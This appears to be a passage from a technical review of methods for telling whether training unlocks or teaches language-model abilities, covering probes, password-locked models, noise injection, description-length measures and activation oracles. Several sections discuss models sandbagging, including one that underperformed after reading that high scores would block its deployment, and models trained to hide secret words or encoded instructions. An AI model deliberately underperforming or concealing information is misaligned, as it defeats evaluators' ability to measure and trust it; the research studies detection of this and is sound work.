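The layer a probe read also mattered. Probes on the middle layers usually kept giving correct answers when Bob appeared, but probes on later layers sometimes switched to Bob's answers. A probe's accuracy on Alice's questions poorly predicted which it would do, so the problem that Christiano and colleagues described does occur in real probes. Mallen and colleagues dealt with it by choosing the earliest layer where a probe came within 5% of its best above-chance performance on data like its training data. This rule doesn't require any of Bob's questions. But they proposed it partly because of the pattern in these models, so it may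 work less well on others.

They also tried two methods that use labels only to decide which end of the scale means "true". One of them, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in the representations along which a statement and its negation get opposite answers. These methods rarely switched to Bob's answers, but each recovered only 54% of the gap. The shares fell to 15% and 36% when the methods were trained on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones, even though being able to train on those questions without labels should have been an advantage.

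Wording also made a difference. For the language model Mistral 7B, the average share across all methods fell from 63% to 41% when the fine-tuning and tests used many phrasings of each question.

This design can show that a probe follows the truth rather than the model's output, but not whether the probe reads the answer from the network or computes it itself. Alice's and Bob's prompts contain the same questions, so a probe that computed the answer from the network's representation of the question would do equally well on both. This is a real possibility for sums. It is less plausible for hemispheres, because a city's name reveals little about its latitude, though the language of the name gives some hint.

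### Skills hidden behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, used a similar design to test fine-tuning. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. The good answers with the password show that the models have the skill. The researchers then tried to bring it out without the password. The main tasks were writing programs, solving maths problems, explaining errors in code, and answering questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects.

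On the tasks that require long answers, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because an option letter carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. For most tasks, fine-tuning brought the models close to their performance with the password. Explaining errors in code was the exception, probably because the models couldn't imitate the reference explanations well.

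A single solved programming problem can't teach a model to program, so these results would look like unlocking even if we didn't know about the password. Training on one easily recognisable group of problems also restored performance on other groups. Training on one locked skill could restore others, including skills behind a different password. The demonstrations contained no answers to those other problems.

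The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When they came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but stayed below their own full ability, however many demonstrations they received. When the experimenters had no good demonstrations but could recognise good answers, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the performance in many cases.

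Another useful control is to give the same training to a model that never had the skill. Deeb and Roger did this for their invented birthdays. For programming, the nearest equivalent in the password experiments is Pythia-1B, the weak model that the locked model imitates. Greenblatt and colleagues trained it on a strong model's solutions to a tenth of the problems, or about 380. It remained much weaker than the strong model, while a locked model often needed only one demonstration. But the locked model has about seven times as many weights as Pythia-1B, so it may simply learn faster. A fair comparison would need a model of the same size with the same general training but no programming, and such models are hard to find.

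This gap matters because tests on locked models can only detect one kind of error, a method's failure to bring out a skill the model has. Since every model tested has the skill, a method can never wrongly report a skill that is absent, and one that taught every skill from scratch would get a perfect score. To detect false alarms, experimenters also have to test models they know lack the skill.

Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, compared fine-tuning with methods that leave the weights unchanged. They tested ordinary password-locked models and a new kind made harder to unlock by circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal representations on chosen inputs. For multiple-choice questions, better prompts alone brought out the hidden skill in both kinds of model, but steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's representations while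 it runs, did not. For programming, only fine-tuning worked on the new kind.

Success through prompting is easier to interpret because no training has taken place. But the prompt itself could still supply the skill, as in Greenblatt and colleagues' example of a prompt that asks a model to translate French words and includes a French-English dictionary. Fine-tuning is harder to interpret, and it was the only method that worked when Hofstätter and colleagues had hidden the skill most thoroughly. They could confirm with the password that the skill had been there all along, but an ordinary model has no password to check with.

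### Changing the weights without supplying answers

An intervention that uses no right answers can't have taught them to the model. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested such an intervention by adding random numbers to the weights of models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. This noise normally makes a model perform worse. But if the weights both produce the right answers and suppress them, the noise may disable the suppression first, and the score then goes up.

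The information-theoretic argument is short. Let θ be the weights, ε the noise and Y the right answers. The noise is independent of both θ and Y, so by the data-processing inequality

I(θ + ε; Y) ≤ I(θ; Y)

The noisy weights therefore contain no more information about the answers than the original weights. If the noisy model answers better than the original on questions that don't contain their own answers, the information must have been in the original weights. The inequality covers only facts, not skills such as arithmetic, but random numbers are no more likely to contain a skill than a fact.

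Tice and colleagues tried noise of about 100 strengths with five random draws, kept the best score, and divided it by the score without noise. This ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models that were trying to do well, and between 1.18 and 10.3 for models told to underperform. Two password-locked models reached ratios of 5.0 and 3.1 without the password, but noise barely changed their best scores when they had the password.

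A high ratio doesn't always mean that the noise has recovered knowledge. The ratio of 10.3 came from a model prompted to answer science questions incorrectly. No score can exceed 100%, so this model must have started below 10%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so noise that only made the model guess would have raised its score at least two and a half times. However, a model needs to know the right answers to avoid them that consistently, so a score this far below chance is itself good evidence of knowledge.

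The result for Mistral Large is more informative, because its task was to solve school maths problems, which are hard to get right by guessing. Its instructions asked for its best performance, but the files it read during the task included a note that developers wouldn't deploy it if it did too well. It solved 66.6% of 30 problems. Two noisy versions solved all 30, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the incentive.

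Tice and colleagues did use the right answers to pick the best noisy version. But choosing one version out of 500 can add at most about nine bits of information (log₂ 500 ≈ 9), which isn't enough to supply ten missing numerical answers. Luck is also an unlikely explanation. If every noisy version still had an independent two-in-three chance of solving each problem, the chance that any of the 500 would solve all 30 would be about 0.3%.

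The method only works if the noise disrupts the suppression before it disrupts the skill. Tice and colleagues warn that harder tasks, such as software engineering, may depend on more fragile abilities. A score that doesn't improve is inconclusive, because the skill may be absent or the suppression may be robust. They also had only one case of a model that underperformed without being instructed or trained to. They don't know whether the method would work on sandbagging that a model learned in training before its release.

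### Whether planted knowledge is easier to find

Experimenters usually plant knowledge by narrow fine-tuning, in which all the training examples have a lot in common. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models trained this way in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, and found that narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually obvious traces. Twenty of the models had learned false facts, for instance about baking cakes; six had trained on harmful advice; six had learned to hide a word in a guessing game; and one had come to prefer cats after training on lists of numbers.

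For each model, Minder and colleagues ran the original and the fine-tuned version on 10,000 unrelated texts from the web. They averaged the difference between the two versions' middle-layer representations at each of the first five word fragments, and used an existing technique to turn these average differences into words. For the model that preferred cats, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the web texts had nothing to do with cats. Adding the difference to the model's representations while it wrote also made its output resemble the fine-tuning data.

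To measure how revealing these traces were, Minder and colleagues gave them to a language model and asked it to identify what each model had been fine-tuned on. With the traces and five test prompts, it got the broad subject right for 91% of the models, compared with 39% when it had 50 prompts but no traces.

The traces appear to be a form of overfitting. If all the fine-tuning texts are about baking, a model can reduce its error by representing baking all the time. When Minder and colleagues replaced this part of the representation with the original model's, the fine-tuned models did worse on their fine-tuning data, and two of the three models tested did better on ordinary web text. Broad fine-tuning, of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant, left little or no trace.

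A decoder may therefore do well on planted knowledge because of a trace that natural knowledge wouldn't leave. It is less clear how much this affects the experiments described earlier. The 33 models didn't include any quirky or password-locked ones, and a trace that reveals the subject of the fine-tuning doesn't reveal the answers to individual questions. Much of the knowledge that Mallen and colleagues' probes had to find, such as which hemisphere a city is in, probably came from pretraining rather than fine-tuning.

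In those experiments, the suppression may be less realistic than the knowledge. Tice and colleagues point to evidence that fine-tuning changes a model's existing mechanisms only slightly. If so, methods that undo a planted habit of underperforming might fail on a habit that developed during a model's main training. Greenblatt and colleagues partly addressed this by training some password-locked models from scratch. The results were broadly similar, but the comparison used a toy task.

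Experimenters can also make planted knowledge less conspicuous. When Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, the traces became much weaker, even with only one unrelated text for every ten about the planted facts. With equal amounts of both, the investigating model's average grade was no longer higher than the mark for naming the broad subject. The mixing also made one of the three models they tried, Llama 3.2 1B, absorb the false facts less well. The effect on the other two was much smaller, so it should be possible to plant facts that a model absorbs properly without leaving such an obvious trace.

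## Counting the bits, examples and parameters that training had to supply

Greenblatt and colleagues could often restore a hidden programming skill with one good demonstration, whereas the weak model Pythia-1B stayed weak after training on about 380. This contrast suggests a test for skills, where experimenters can't rely on independent facts. A little information should be enough if the network already has the skill, because training only has to indicate which skill to use rather than supply the skill itself. Researchers have counted bits, examples and trainable parameters to try to measure how much the training supplied.

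### Sending labels to someone who is learning

The bit count relies on a link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the right label probability p, an efficient code can send that label in −log₂ p bits. A label with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 takes 2 bits, and one with probability 0.93 takes about 0.1 bits.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, applied this to probes. They imagine that Alice has a network's representations and the right labels, while Bob has only the representations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A trained probe would compress them well, but Bob can't decode the message without the same probe, and sending its weights also takes bits. An online code avoids sending the weights:

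1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design, its random starting weights and how to train it.
2. Alice sends a small first block of labels without using the probe. With K possible labels, each one costs log₂ K bits.
3. Both of them train the probe on that block. Because they follow the same procedure, their probes stay identical.
4. Alice encodes the next block using the probe's probabilities, and Bob uses the same probabilities to decode it.
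5. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far, and Alice encodes the next block with the improved probe. They continue until Bob has all the labels.

The length of the whole message is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, p_i is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the right labels, and the sum runs over all the later blocks. Apart from the first block, this is the probe's total loss on labels it hasn't yet trained on. The message is short only if the probe ends up predicting well and gets there with few examples. Usable information, by contrast, assumes that the observer has already found the best decoder.

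Voita and Titov used this code to repeat Hewitt and Liang's comparison of real part-of-speech tags with random tags. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and took ELMo's representations as input. They encoded the tags of about 950,000 words in blocks, starting with 0.1% of the tags and roughly doubling the total with each block. Without a model, the message would take about 5,100 kilobits (thousands of bits).

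| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input layer | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First layer above it | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

On the input layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. This layer gives each word a fixed vector, which is enough to look up a word's random tag but not to tell whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. The random tags still took nearly twice as many bits to encode, because the probe needed many more examples to learn them. When Voita and Titov tried ten probe sizes and designs on this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in most cases, but code length was always shorter for the real tags. The first layer also ranked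 above the second by code length with every random seed they tried, while the order by accuracy sometimes reversed.

They checked the results with a second method, the variational code, in which Alice does send the probe's weights, but only as precisely as necessary, to save bits. The two codes gave similar lengths. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes both as the standard methods for deep networks. The variational code also removes units that the probe doesn't need. For the first layer above the input, it cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for random ones.

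Hewitt and Liang showed the difference between real and random tags by shrinking the probe, and Zhang and Bowman separated trained from untrained networks by shrinking the training set. Voita and Titov argue that both methods indirectly measured the effort a probe needs, and that code length measures it without a search for the right settings.

Some of the gap between real and random tags was inevitable, though. Nobody can predict a new word's random tag, so Alice has to use the full number of bits at least once for every distinct word. The gap shows that the real tags have some regularity that a probe can learn from fewer examples, but it doesn't show that ELMo computed the tags. The linear probe that does its own adding may also need few examples, which would make its code short too.

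Code lengths, like accuracies, are more informative when compared with those of an untrained network. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained input layer and replaced the weights above it with random ones. On a larger set of sentences, encoding the part-of-speech labels took 462 kilobits with the input layer alone, 294 with the random layers and 192 with the first trained layer. The random layers, which mix each word with its neighbours, therefore saved 168 kilobits over the input layer, while the trained layer saved 270. For labelling phrases, such as noun phrases, the random layers saved 68 kilobits and the trained layer saved 579. ELMo's training evidently contributed much more to labelling phrases than to tagging words, although the probe reached 78% accuracy on phrases with the random layers.

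### Surplus and excess description length

A long code can mean that the model had a lot to learn or that the labels are partly unpredictable. In 2021, Whitney and colleagues proposed surplus description length, which separates the two by subtracting the bits that even the best possible model would need. Donoway and colleagues adapted it to fine-tuning.

In their version, Alice and Bob start with identical copies of a pretrained language model, and Alice encodes even the first label with that model's predictions. Anything the model can already do therefore shortens the message from the beginning. Let θ₀ be the model's starting weights, θᵢ its weights after training on the first i examples, and ℓ(θ; x, y) = −log₂ p_θ(y | x) the cost of label y for input x. The code length for n examples is

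code length = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Surplus description length (SDL) and excess description length (EDL) are then

SDL = code length − n × L*

EDL = code length − n × L_test(θ*)

L* is the lowest average loss that any setting of the weights could reach on data of this kind. L_test(θ*) is the average loss of the final model on new labels. Researchers seldom know L*, but they can measure L_test on held-out examples. Training may continue for many passes through the data, but only the first pass counts towards the code length, because after that Bob already has every label. Combining the two definitions gives

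EDL = SDL + n × (L* − L_test(θ*))

The term in brackets is never positive, so the excess is never larger than the surplus, and the two are equal if training finds the best possible model. On a graph of the loss against the number of examples seen, the excess is the area between the learning curve and a horizontal line at the final test loss.

An invented example shows what the formula measures. A model trains on 100 yes-or-no labels. In each of three cases, it ends up predicting all 100 correctly with near certainty, so training accuracy doesn't distinguish the cases.

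In the first case, the model already has the skill. The first five labels take 1 bit each to encode, as if the model were guessing. Training then brings out the skill, and the other 95 labels take 0.1 bits each, which is also the final loss on new labels. The code length is 5 + 9.5 = 14.5 bits. Encoding 100 new labels with the final model would take 10 bits, so the excess is 4.5 bits.

In the second case, the model learns the skill from the examples. The code length per label falls steadily from 1 bit to 0.1, averaging 0.55, so the total code length is 55 bits and the excess is about 45.

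In the third case, the model memorises. Each label takes 1 bit to encode when it first appears, because the labels already stored don't help predict it. New labels still take 1 bit at the end, so the excess is 100 − 100 = 0.

| Case | Code length | Cost of 100 new labels | Excess | Code length minus final cost of the training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocking | 14.5 bits | 10 bits | 4.5 bits | 14.5 bits |
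| Relearning the skill | 55 bits | 10 bits | 45 bits | 55 bits |
| Memorising | 100 bits | 100 bits | 0 bits | 100 bits |

The last column follows Voita and Titov's estimate of how much information a trained probe contains. They subtracted the number of bits the final probe would need to encode its training labels, which is almost zero if it fits them perfectly. By that calculation, the memoriser contains the most information. Donoway and colleagues instead subtract the number of bits needed to encode new labels, so the total excludes information that doesn't help with new examples.

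A small excess therefore can't be evidence of unlocking by itself, because a model that only memorises has the smallest excess, zero. A model that could do the task openly before training would also have an excess of zero, since its loss would be 0.1 bits per label from the start. The final test loss distinguishes the two, because it is 1 bit per label for the memoriser, no better than guessing, and 0.1 bits for the model that could already do the task.

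The memoriser's surplus, unlike its excess, depends on how well the best possible model could predict the labels. If a coin toss had decided the labels, the best possible loss would be 1 bit per label and the surplus would also be zero. But suppose the labels follow a rule that would let the best model predict them at 0.1 bits per label, and the memoriser failed to find it. The surplus is then 100 − 10 = 90 bits because it includes what the model should have learned, while the excess is still zero because the model learned nothing that helps it predict new labels.

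### The excess at different numbers of examples

Donoway and colleagues also predict how the excess changes as the training set grows. In one of their simplified models, a task consists of K separate concepts. Each example concerns one of them at random, and seeing a concept once reduces the cost of all later examples of it by Δ bits. After n examples the expected excess is approximately

EDL ≈ KΔ × [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)]

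With 100 concepts and a saving of 1 bit each, the excess is about 0.05 bits per example after ten examples. It rises to about 0.3 at 179 examples and falls back to 0.1 at 1,000, by which time the examples have covered nearly every concept. When training unlocks a skill, the model has little to learn from the examples. If the total excess stays at 4.5 bits, the excess per example falls from the start, to 0.045 bits at 100 examples and 0.0045 at 1,000. Donoway and colleagues therefore expect the excess per example to rise at first when a model is learning something new, but to fall from the start when training brings out what the model already had.

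However, the learner in this simplified model is a lookup table that stores each concept the first time it appears. It does well on the test because the same concepts appear again. A memorised mapping can therefore produce a rising curve and a large excess if training items recur in the test, as they did with Hewitt and Liang's random tags. The excess of zero in the invented example required new items that shared nothing with the old ones.

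### How few parameters are enough

Capping the number of trainable parameters, the weights that training may change, is a cruder way to limit how much training can supply. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) describes experiments that trained only a few randomly chosen parameters of a language model. This training was scored by the share of the gap it closed between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

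Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. As the number of parameters increased, the share recovered followed a logistic curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then flattening. The pattern held across subjects, task formats and model families, including models that reason before they answer. The paper presents these counts as upper bounds on the number required, and describes the method only as "a potential route" to distinguishing unlocking from teaching.

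We can estimate how much information these parameters could hold. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) puts the capacity of a fully fine-tuned model at 3.95 bits per parameter, close to an earlier figure of 3.6 for models trained from scratch on random text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At 4 bits each, 10 parameters would hold 40 bits and 100 would hold 400. These totals are rough, since the estimates come from models with far more trainable parameters.

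Four hundred bits could store the answers to 200 four-option questions, but those answers would not help with new questions. Any improvement on new questions must come either from abilities the model already had or from a rule short enough to fit in a few hundred bits. One such rule is to answer with a single letter, which might account for a good part of the first 50%. The 95% figure is harder to interpret because ten thousand parameters could hold 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes, which is enough for a useful computer program.

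Percentages can make a small set of parameters look more restrictive than it is. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained an adapter for Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with about 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 written solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a network's weight matrices fixed and adds to each one the product of two much thinner matrices. At rank 1, the thinnest setting, these are a single column and a single row. The adapter had less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the model had parameters.

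| Test | Original model | With the adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (maths problems) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

An adapter with 0.03% as many parameters as a 32-billion-parameter model still has nearly 10 million. At 4 bits each, these parameters could store about 40 million bits, or roughly 4 bits for each of the 10 million word fragments in the training data. The adapter's size therefore doesn't rule out that it learned a good deal from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Two results are better evidence that the model already had most of the ability. It solved 83% of the MATH500 problems before this training, and 1,000 examples were enough for the rest of the gain. Ward and colleagues studied only this model, and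 they suspect that training on larger datasets would produce mechanisms that theirs lacked.

*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports that adapters can store new knowledge, up to a limit that rises with their rank. They seem to be worse at storing arbitrary associations. In a test in *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (2025), models had to memorise highly random mappings. The best adapter, at rank 256, still had a loss about 4.5 bits above the minimum, compared with 2.1 bits for full fine-tuning. Using a small adapter therefore makes memorisation a less likely explanation for success, but it does much less to prevent the model from learning a simple rule.

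The number of parameters needed also depends on factors other than what the network already knows. *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) found that training randomly chosen parameters could come close to full fine-tuning with the right learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. With the wrong learning rate, the same model would seem to need more parameters. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) restricted training to a small number of random combinations of weights. A small image classifier needed more combinations to distinguish 100 categories than ten, although the network was almost the same size, so a low count may mean only that the task is easy.

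### A controlled test of prior knowledge

*Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper, measures the excess directly in experiments on tasks that included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. It finds that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform comparably, and in many cases takes only a few bits from a single example.

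This result is circular if experimenters sort tasks into "known" and "unknown" by how quickly models learn them. The controlled test avoids that by changing what the model knows. Donoway and colleagues describe it briefly in the theoretical paper that accompanies the experiments. The experimenters chose a task that the model had to learn from scratch. Before training the model on that task, they taught it a skill the task required, such as multiplication written with operator symbols. The information thresholds on the task then fell by a factor of about 10 to 100, and the excess per example changed from the rising pattern to the falling one.

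This is good evidence that prior knowledge reduces the excess, since the experimenters supplied the knowledge themselves. It is weaker evidence that a small excess indicates prior knowledge of the skill. Practice at multiplication also gives a model practice with digits, the layout of sums and giving numbers as answers, and any of these might make the target task easier to learn. An experimenter could check by teaching another model addition in the same notation. If that model's excess on multiplication stayed high, learning multiplication itself must have lowered the first model's excess. *Bits That Count* claims only a causal link with "prior relevant knowledge about the task", which is broader than already being able to do the task.

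When the experimenters shuffled the labels among the examples, the excess fell almost to zero. Shuffled labels keep the same format, so this also suggests that learning how to present an answer contributed little in these experiments.

Donoway and colleagues also report how much information an adapter can take in before it falls behind full fine-tuning. The threshold was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of excess per trainable parameter when the model already had the ability, and more than 1 bit when training had to supply it. They don't yet have a theoretical explanation for these values. If we apply them to the invented example anyway, the unlocking case, with an excess of 4.5 bits, needs between 45 and 450 trainable parameters, while the relearning case, with ten times the excess, needs no more than about 45. Experimenters who counted only parameters could easily mistake one case for the other.

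### Why a small number of bits is not proof

Learning a skill from few bits is most convincing as evidence of prior knowledge when the skill would take a great many bits to specify, as with the single demonstrations that unlocked programming. If one solved problem contains 300 bits that the model couldn't predict, that is far too few to describe how to program.

This reasoning fails for simple rules. Suppose someone invents the word "dax" for whole numbers above a secret threshold and shows a learner labelled examples. If there are 100 possible thresholds and the learner starts by treating them all as equally likely, encoding the labels takes at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits in total, however many examples there are. The excess is therefore at most 6.6 bits, close to the 4.5 bits of the unlocking case. Yet no model could have learned what "dax" meant before someone invented it. A language model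 would already represent the size of numbers, and training would supply the threshold.

Donoway and colleagues use similar arithmetic to explain why one example can unlock so much. If a model has eight skills it might apply to a task, an example that identifies the right one supplies log₂ 8 = 3 bits. But picking one of eight simple rules that the model has never used also takes 3 bits. The count depends on the number of candidates and the probability the learner assigns to each, and a rule can have a high probability because it is simple.

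Training settings can also turn a small excess into a large one. Donoway and colleagues prove that the excess depends on the training algorithm, using the example of a learning rate cut to a tenth. Suppose this cut makes the skill in the invented unlocking case appear after 50 labels instead of five. The code length is then 50 + 5 = 55 bits and the excess is 45, the same as for relearning the skill. Processing the examples in batches of 50 would have at least as large an effect, because Alice must encode the whole first batch before the model has trained on anything. Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as a real feature of learning, and advise experimenters to keep the algorithm the same when they compare tasks or models. That makes comparisons fairer, but it doesn't give us a fixed number of bits below which we could call something unlocking.

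Voita and Titov's procedure should be less sensitive to such settings, because they train the probe until it stops improving before they encode each new block. This repeated training is practical for a probe but much less so for a large language model.

Learning the format of an answer can also look like unlocking. A model that doesn't know the right answers might start by replying in full sentences when the task calls for "yes" or "no". Encoding the first label takes 5.5 bits because the model gave that word a low probability. The model then learns to answer "yes" or "no" at random, so each of the other 99 labels takes 1 bit. The total code length is 104.5 bits, and the final model would need 100 bits to encode 100 new labels. The excess is 4.5 bits, as in the unlocking case. A test that marks full sentences as wrong would also show accuracy rising from 0% to 50% after one example.

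The final test loss of 1 bit per label again reveals the problem, but in practice a model may learn the format and part of the skill together. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that contain the answer, or teaching the format separately beforehand. If the answer is a single word, the experimenter can compare only the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

A model that memorises can even have a negative excess. Donoway and colleagues state that with random labels the expected excess is zero. Their argument that it can't fall below zero relies on an earlier theorem, which assumes that no training step makes predictions on new data worse on average. They acknowledge that algorithms that memorise at the expense of generalisation may break this assumption. Suppose a model memorises 100 coin tosses over many passes and becomes so overconfident that it gives one of the two answers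 a probability of 99% on every new item. It is right half the time, so its average loss is

½ × (−log₂ 0.99) + ½ × (−log₂ 0.01) ≈ 3.3 bits

The first pass used about 100 bits, but the final model would need about 333 bits for 100 new labels, so the excess is about −233 bits. The random-label result therefore holds only if the model's confidence on new items stays close to its accuracy, for example because the experimenter stops training before the model overfits.

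A clearly negative value is a useful warning, but a partial reduction of this kind is harder to notice. If the model in the relearning case became overconfident and its final loss rose from 0.1 to 0.5 bits, its excess would fall from 45 bits to 5. It would then seem to have needed hardly any teaching, even though its code length would still be 55 bits.

A high count doesn't prove relearning either. A model might need many bits to recover something it never lost if it hides each of its abilities separately or has been through an unlearning method designed to slow relearning.

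With independent facts, a positive excess is evidence for unlocking, whereas with skills a large excess is evidence for relearning. If a model doesn't know any of the facts, every label takes the full number of bits to encode, the final model still guesses on new facts, and the excess is zero or less once the experimenter has removed the effect of format. If the model has been suppressing facts it knows, a few examples may bring back the rest, which gives a positive excess and a low test loss. But an experimenter with independent facts hardly needs to count bits, because accuracy on the held-out facts already distinguishes unlocking from learning.

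## When the decoder is itself a language model

Counting bits measures how much information training added to a decoder. A verbaliser is a language model, so it already contains a lot of information before that training begins. It can answer almost any question about the activations of another network, the target, including kinds of question it wasn't trained on, but its answers may come from the information it already had rather than from those activations.

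In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) hold verbalisers to the standard of conveying privileged information, which someone can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by ordinary use, such as prompting. We learn nothing about the target model from a description that only repeats the model's input or adds what any language model could infer from it, because we already had the input.

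### How activations get into a language model

The verbaliser is normally a copy of the target, since two copies of one model represent things in the same form. Its prompt contains placeholder symbols, such as question marks, and usually a question in ordinary words. The experimenter replaces the verbaliser's vectors at the placeholders with activations from the target, or adds the activations to those vectors. The verbaliser then processes the prompt as usual and writes an answer.

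Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a copy of the target model as the decoder, with no further training. The experimenter takes one vector from the target, typically at the last token of its input, and inserts it into a question or an unfinished sentence given to the decoder. The decoder can also be a different model, but if it belongs to another model family, the experimenter first has to fit a linear map from the target's representations to the decoder's.

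LatentQA, from Pan, Chen and Steinhardt in the same year, trains the verbaliser. In each training conversation, an assistant follows an instruction, such as "talk like a pirate". The verbaliser receives activations from the conversation, often one layer's activations for every word fragment, and learns to answer questions such as what tone the assistant takes. The researchers know the right answers because they chose the instructions.

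Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to about a million examples. Some 64,000 come from the LatentQA data. Another 336,000 turn seven existing datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. The remaining 600,000 ask for the words just before or after the recorded activations, which requires no labels. To insert an activation v at a placeholder whose own vector is h, they compute

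h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The added part is therefore always as long as h, and one oracle can take activations from different layers, or differences between two activations, without adjustment. The formula also discards the length of v, so the oracle can't report anything that the target stores only there.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method at Anthropic that needs no questions or answers. They train two copies of the target together. The verbaliser writes a description z of an activation h, and the second copy, the reconstructor R, tries to recover h from the description alone. Training reduces the average of

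‖h − R(z)‖²

Both copies are first trained on summaries of the text that led up to each activation. This recovers 30–40% of the variation in the activations, and reinforcement learning raises the share to 60–80%.

A good reconstruction requires an informative description, but the reconstructor also has knowledge of its own. If the description mentions Marie Curie, the reconstructor can fill in much of what the target normally represents at her name, so a good reconstruction doesn't confirm every claim in the description.

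### The case for one general decoder

A probe for birth decades is trained only on birth decades and can use all its capacity to memorise them. An oracle trained on a million varied examples may not have been trained on the question it is asked, in which case it has no memorised answers to that question. Karvonen and colleagues went further by training their oracles only on activations from original models, then applying them to fine-tuned copies that had learned something new. Neither the oracle's weights nor the text the target was processing contained the new information. If the oracle reports that information more often than it would by guessing, it must have read it from the activations.

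One test used twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to play Taboo, a game in which the model gives clues to a secret word but never says it. Karvonen and colleagues recorded activations while someone demanded the word and the model declined to give it. Their oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. In another test, the target model received an encoded instruction and followed it without revealing it. The oracle recovered 59% of these instructions, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of this kind.

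The fine-tuning data for the Taboo models was 90% ordinary conversation, which should have weakened the conspicuous traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves. But an experimenter could also extract secrets without looking inside the models, by starting a sentence with "The secret is" and letting the model finish it. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, such methods beat the oracle. A secret that prompting can extract isn't privileged by Li and colleagues' definition, even if the oracle read it from the activations.

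For the third test, PersonaQA, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned several models on biographies of 100 invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They adapted the test from the first version of Li and colleagues' paper. The fine-tuned model read only "My name is" and a name, and the oracle had to give the person's attributes from the activations. On the open models, the oracle's accuracy was about 14%, compared with 5% for an untrained copy of the original model.

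That is low, but better than guessing. Many of the attributes belonged to only three to five of the 100 people, so giving the same answer every time would be right about 3% to 5% of the time. The attributes were also unrelated to the names. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly, so the oracle missed most of the facts these models could produce. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the models fell to near chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions, which suggests that they had not learned the facts very robustly.

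More varied training data generally helped. The full mixture gave the best result in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. When Karvonen and colleagues held the number of examples at 400,000 and used 60% of them for predicting nearby words, most scores rose. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35% on the invented people, but the different training mixtures did about equally well there.

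These gains support the claim that a general decoder can read facts it has never seen. They don't show that an oracle usually gets its right answers this way, because practice at predicting nearby words also makes it better at recovering the target's input text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes of the published Qwen3 oracles to this text inversion, and others to the oracles' own abilities as language models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw an extreme case in oracles first trained on two or three million passages to reproduce the preceding text. In one test, these oracles ignored the question and tried to reproduce the text.

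### The same answers from the text alone

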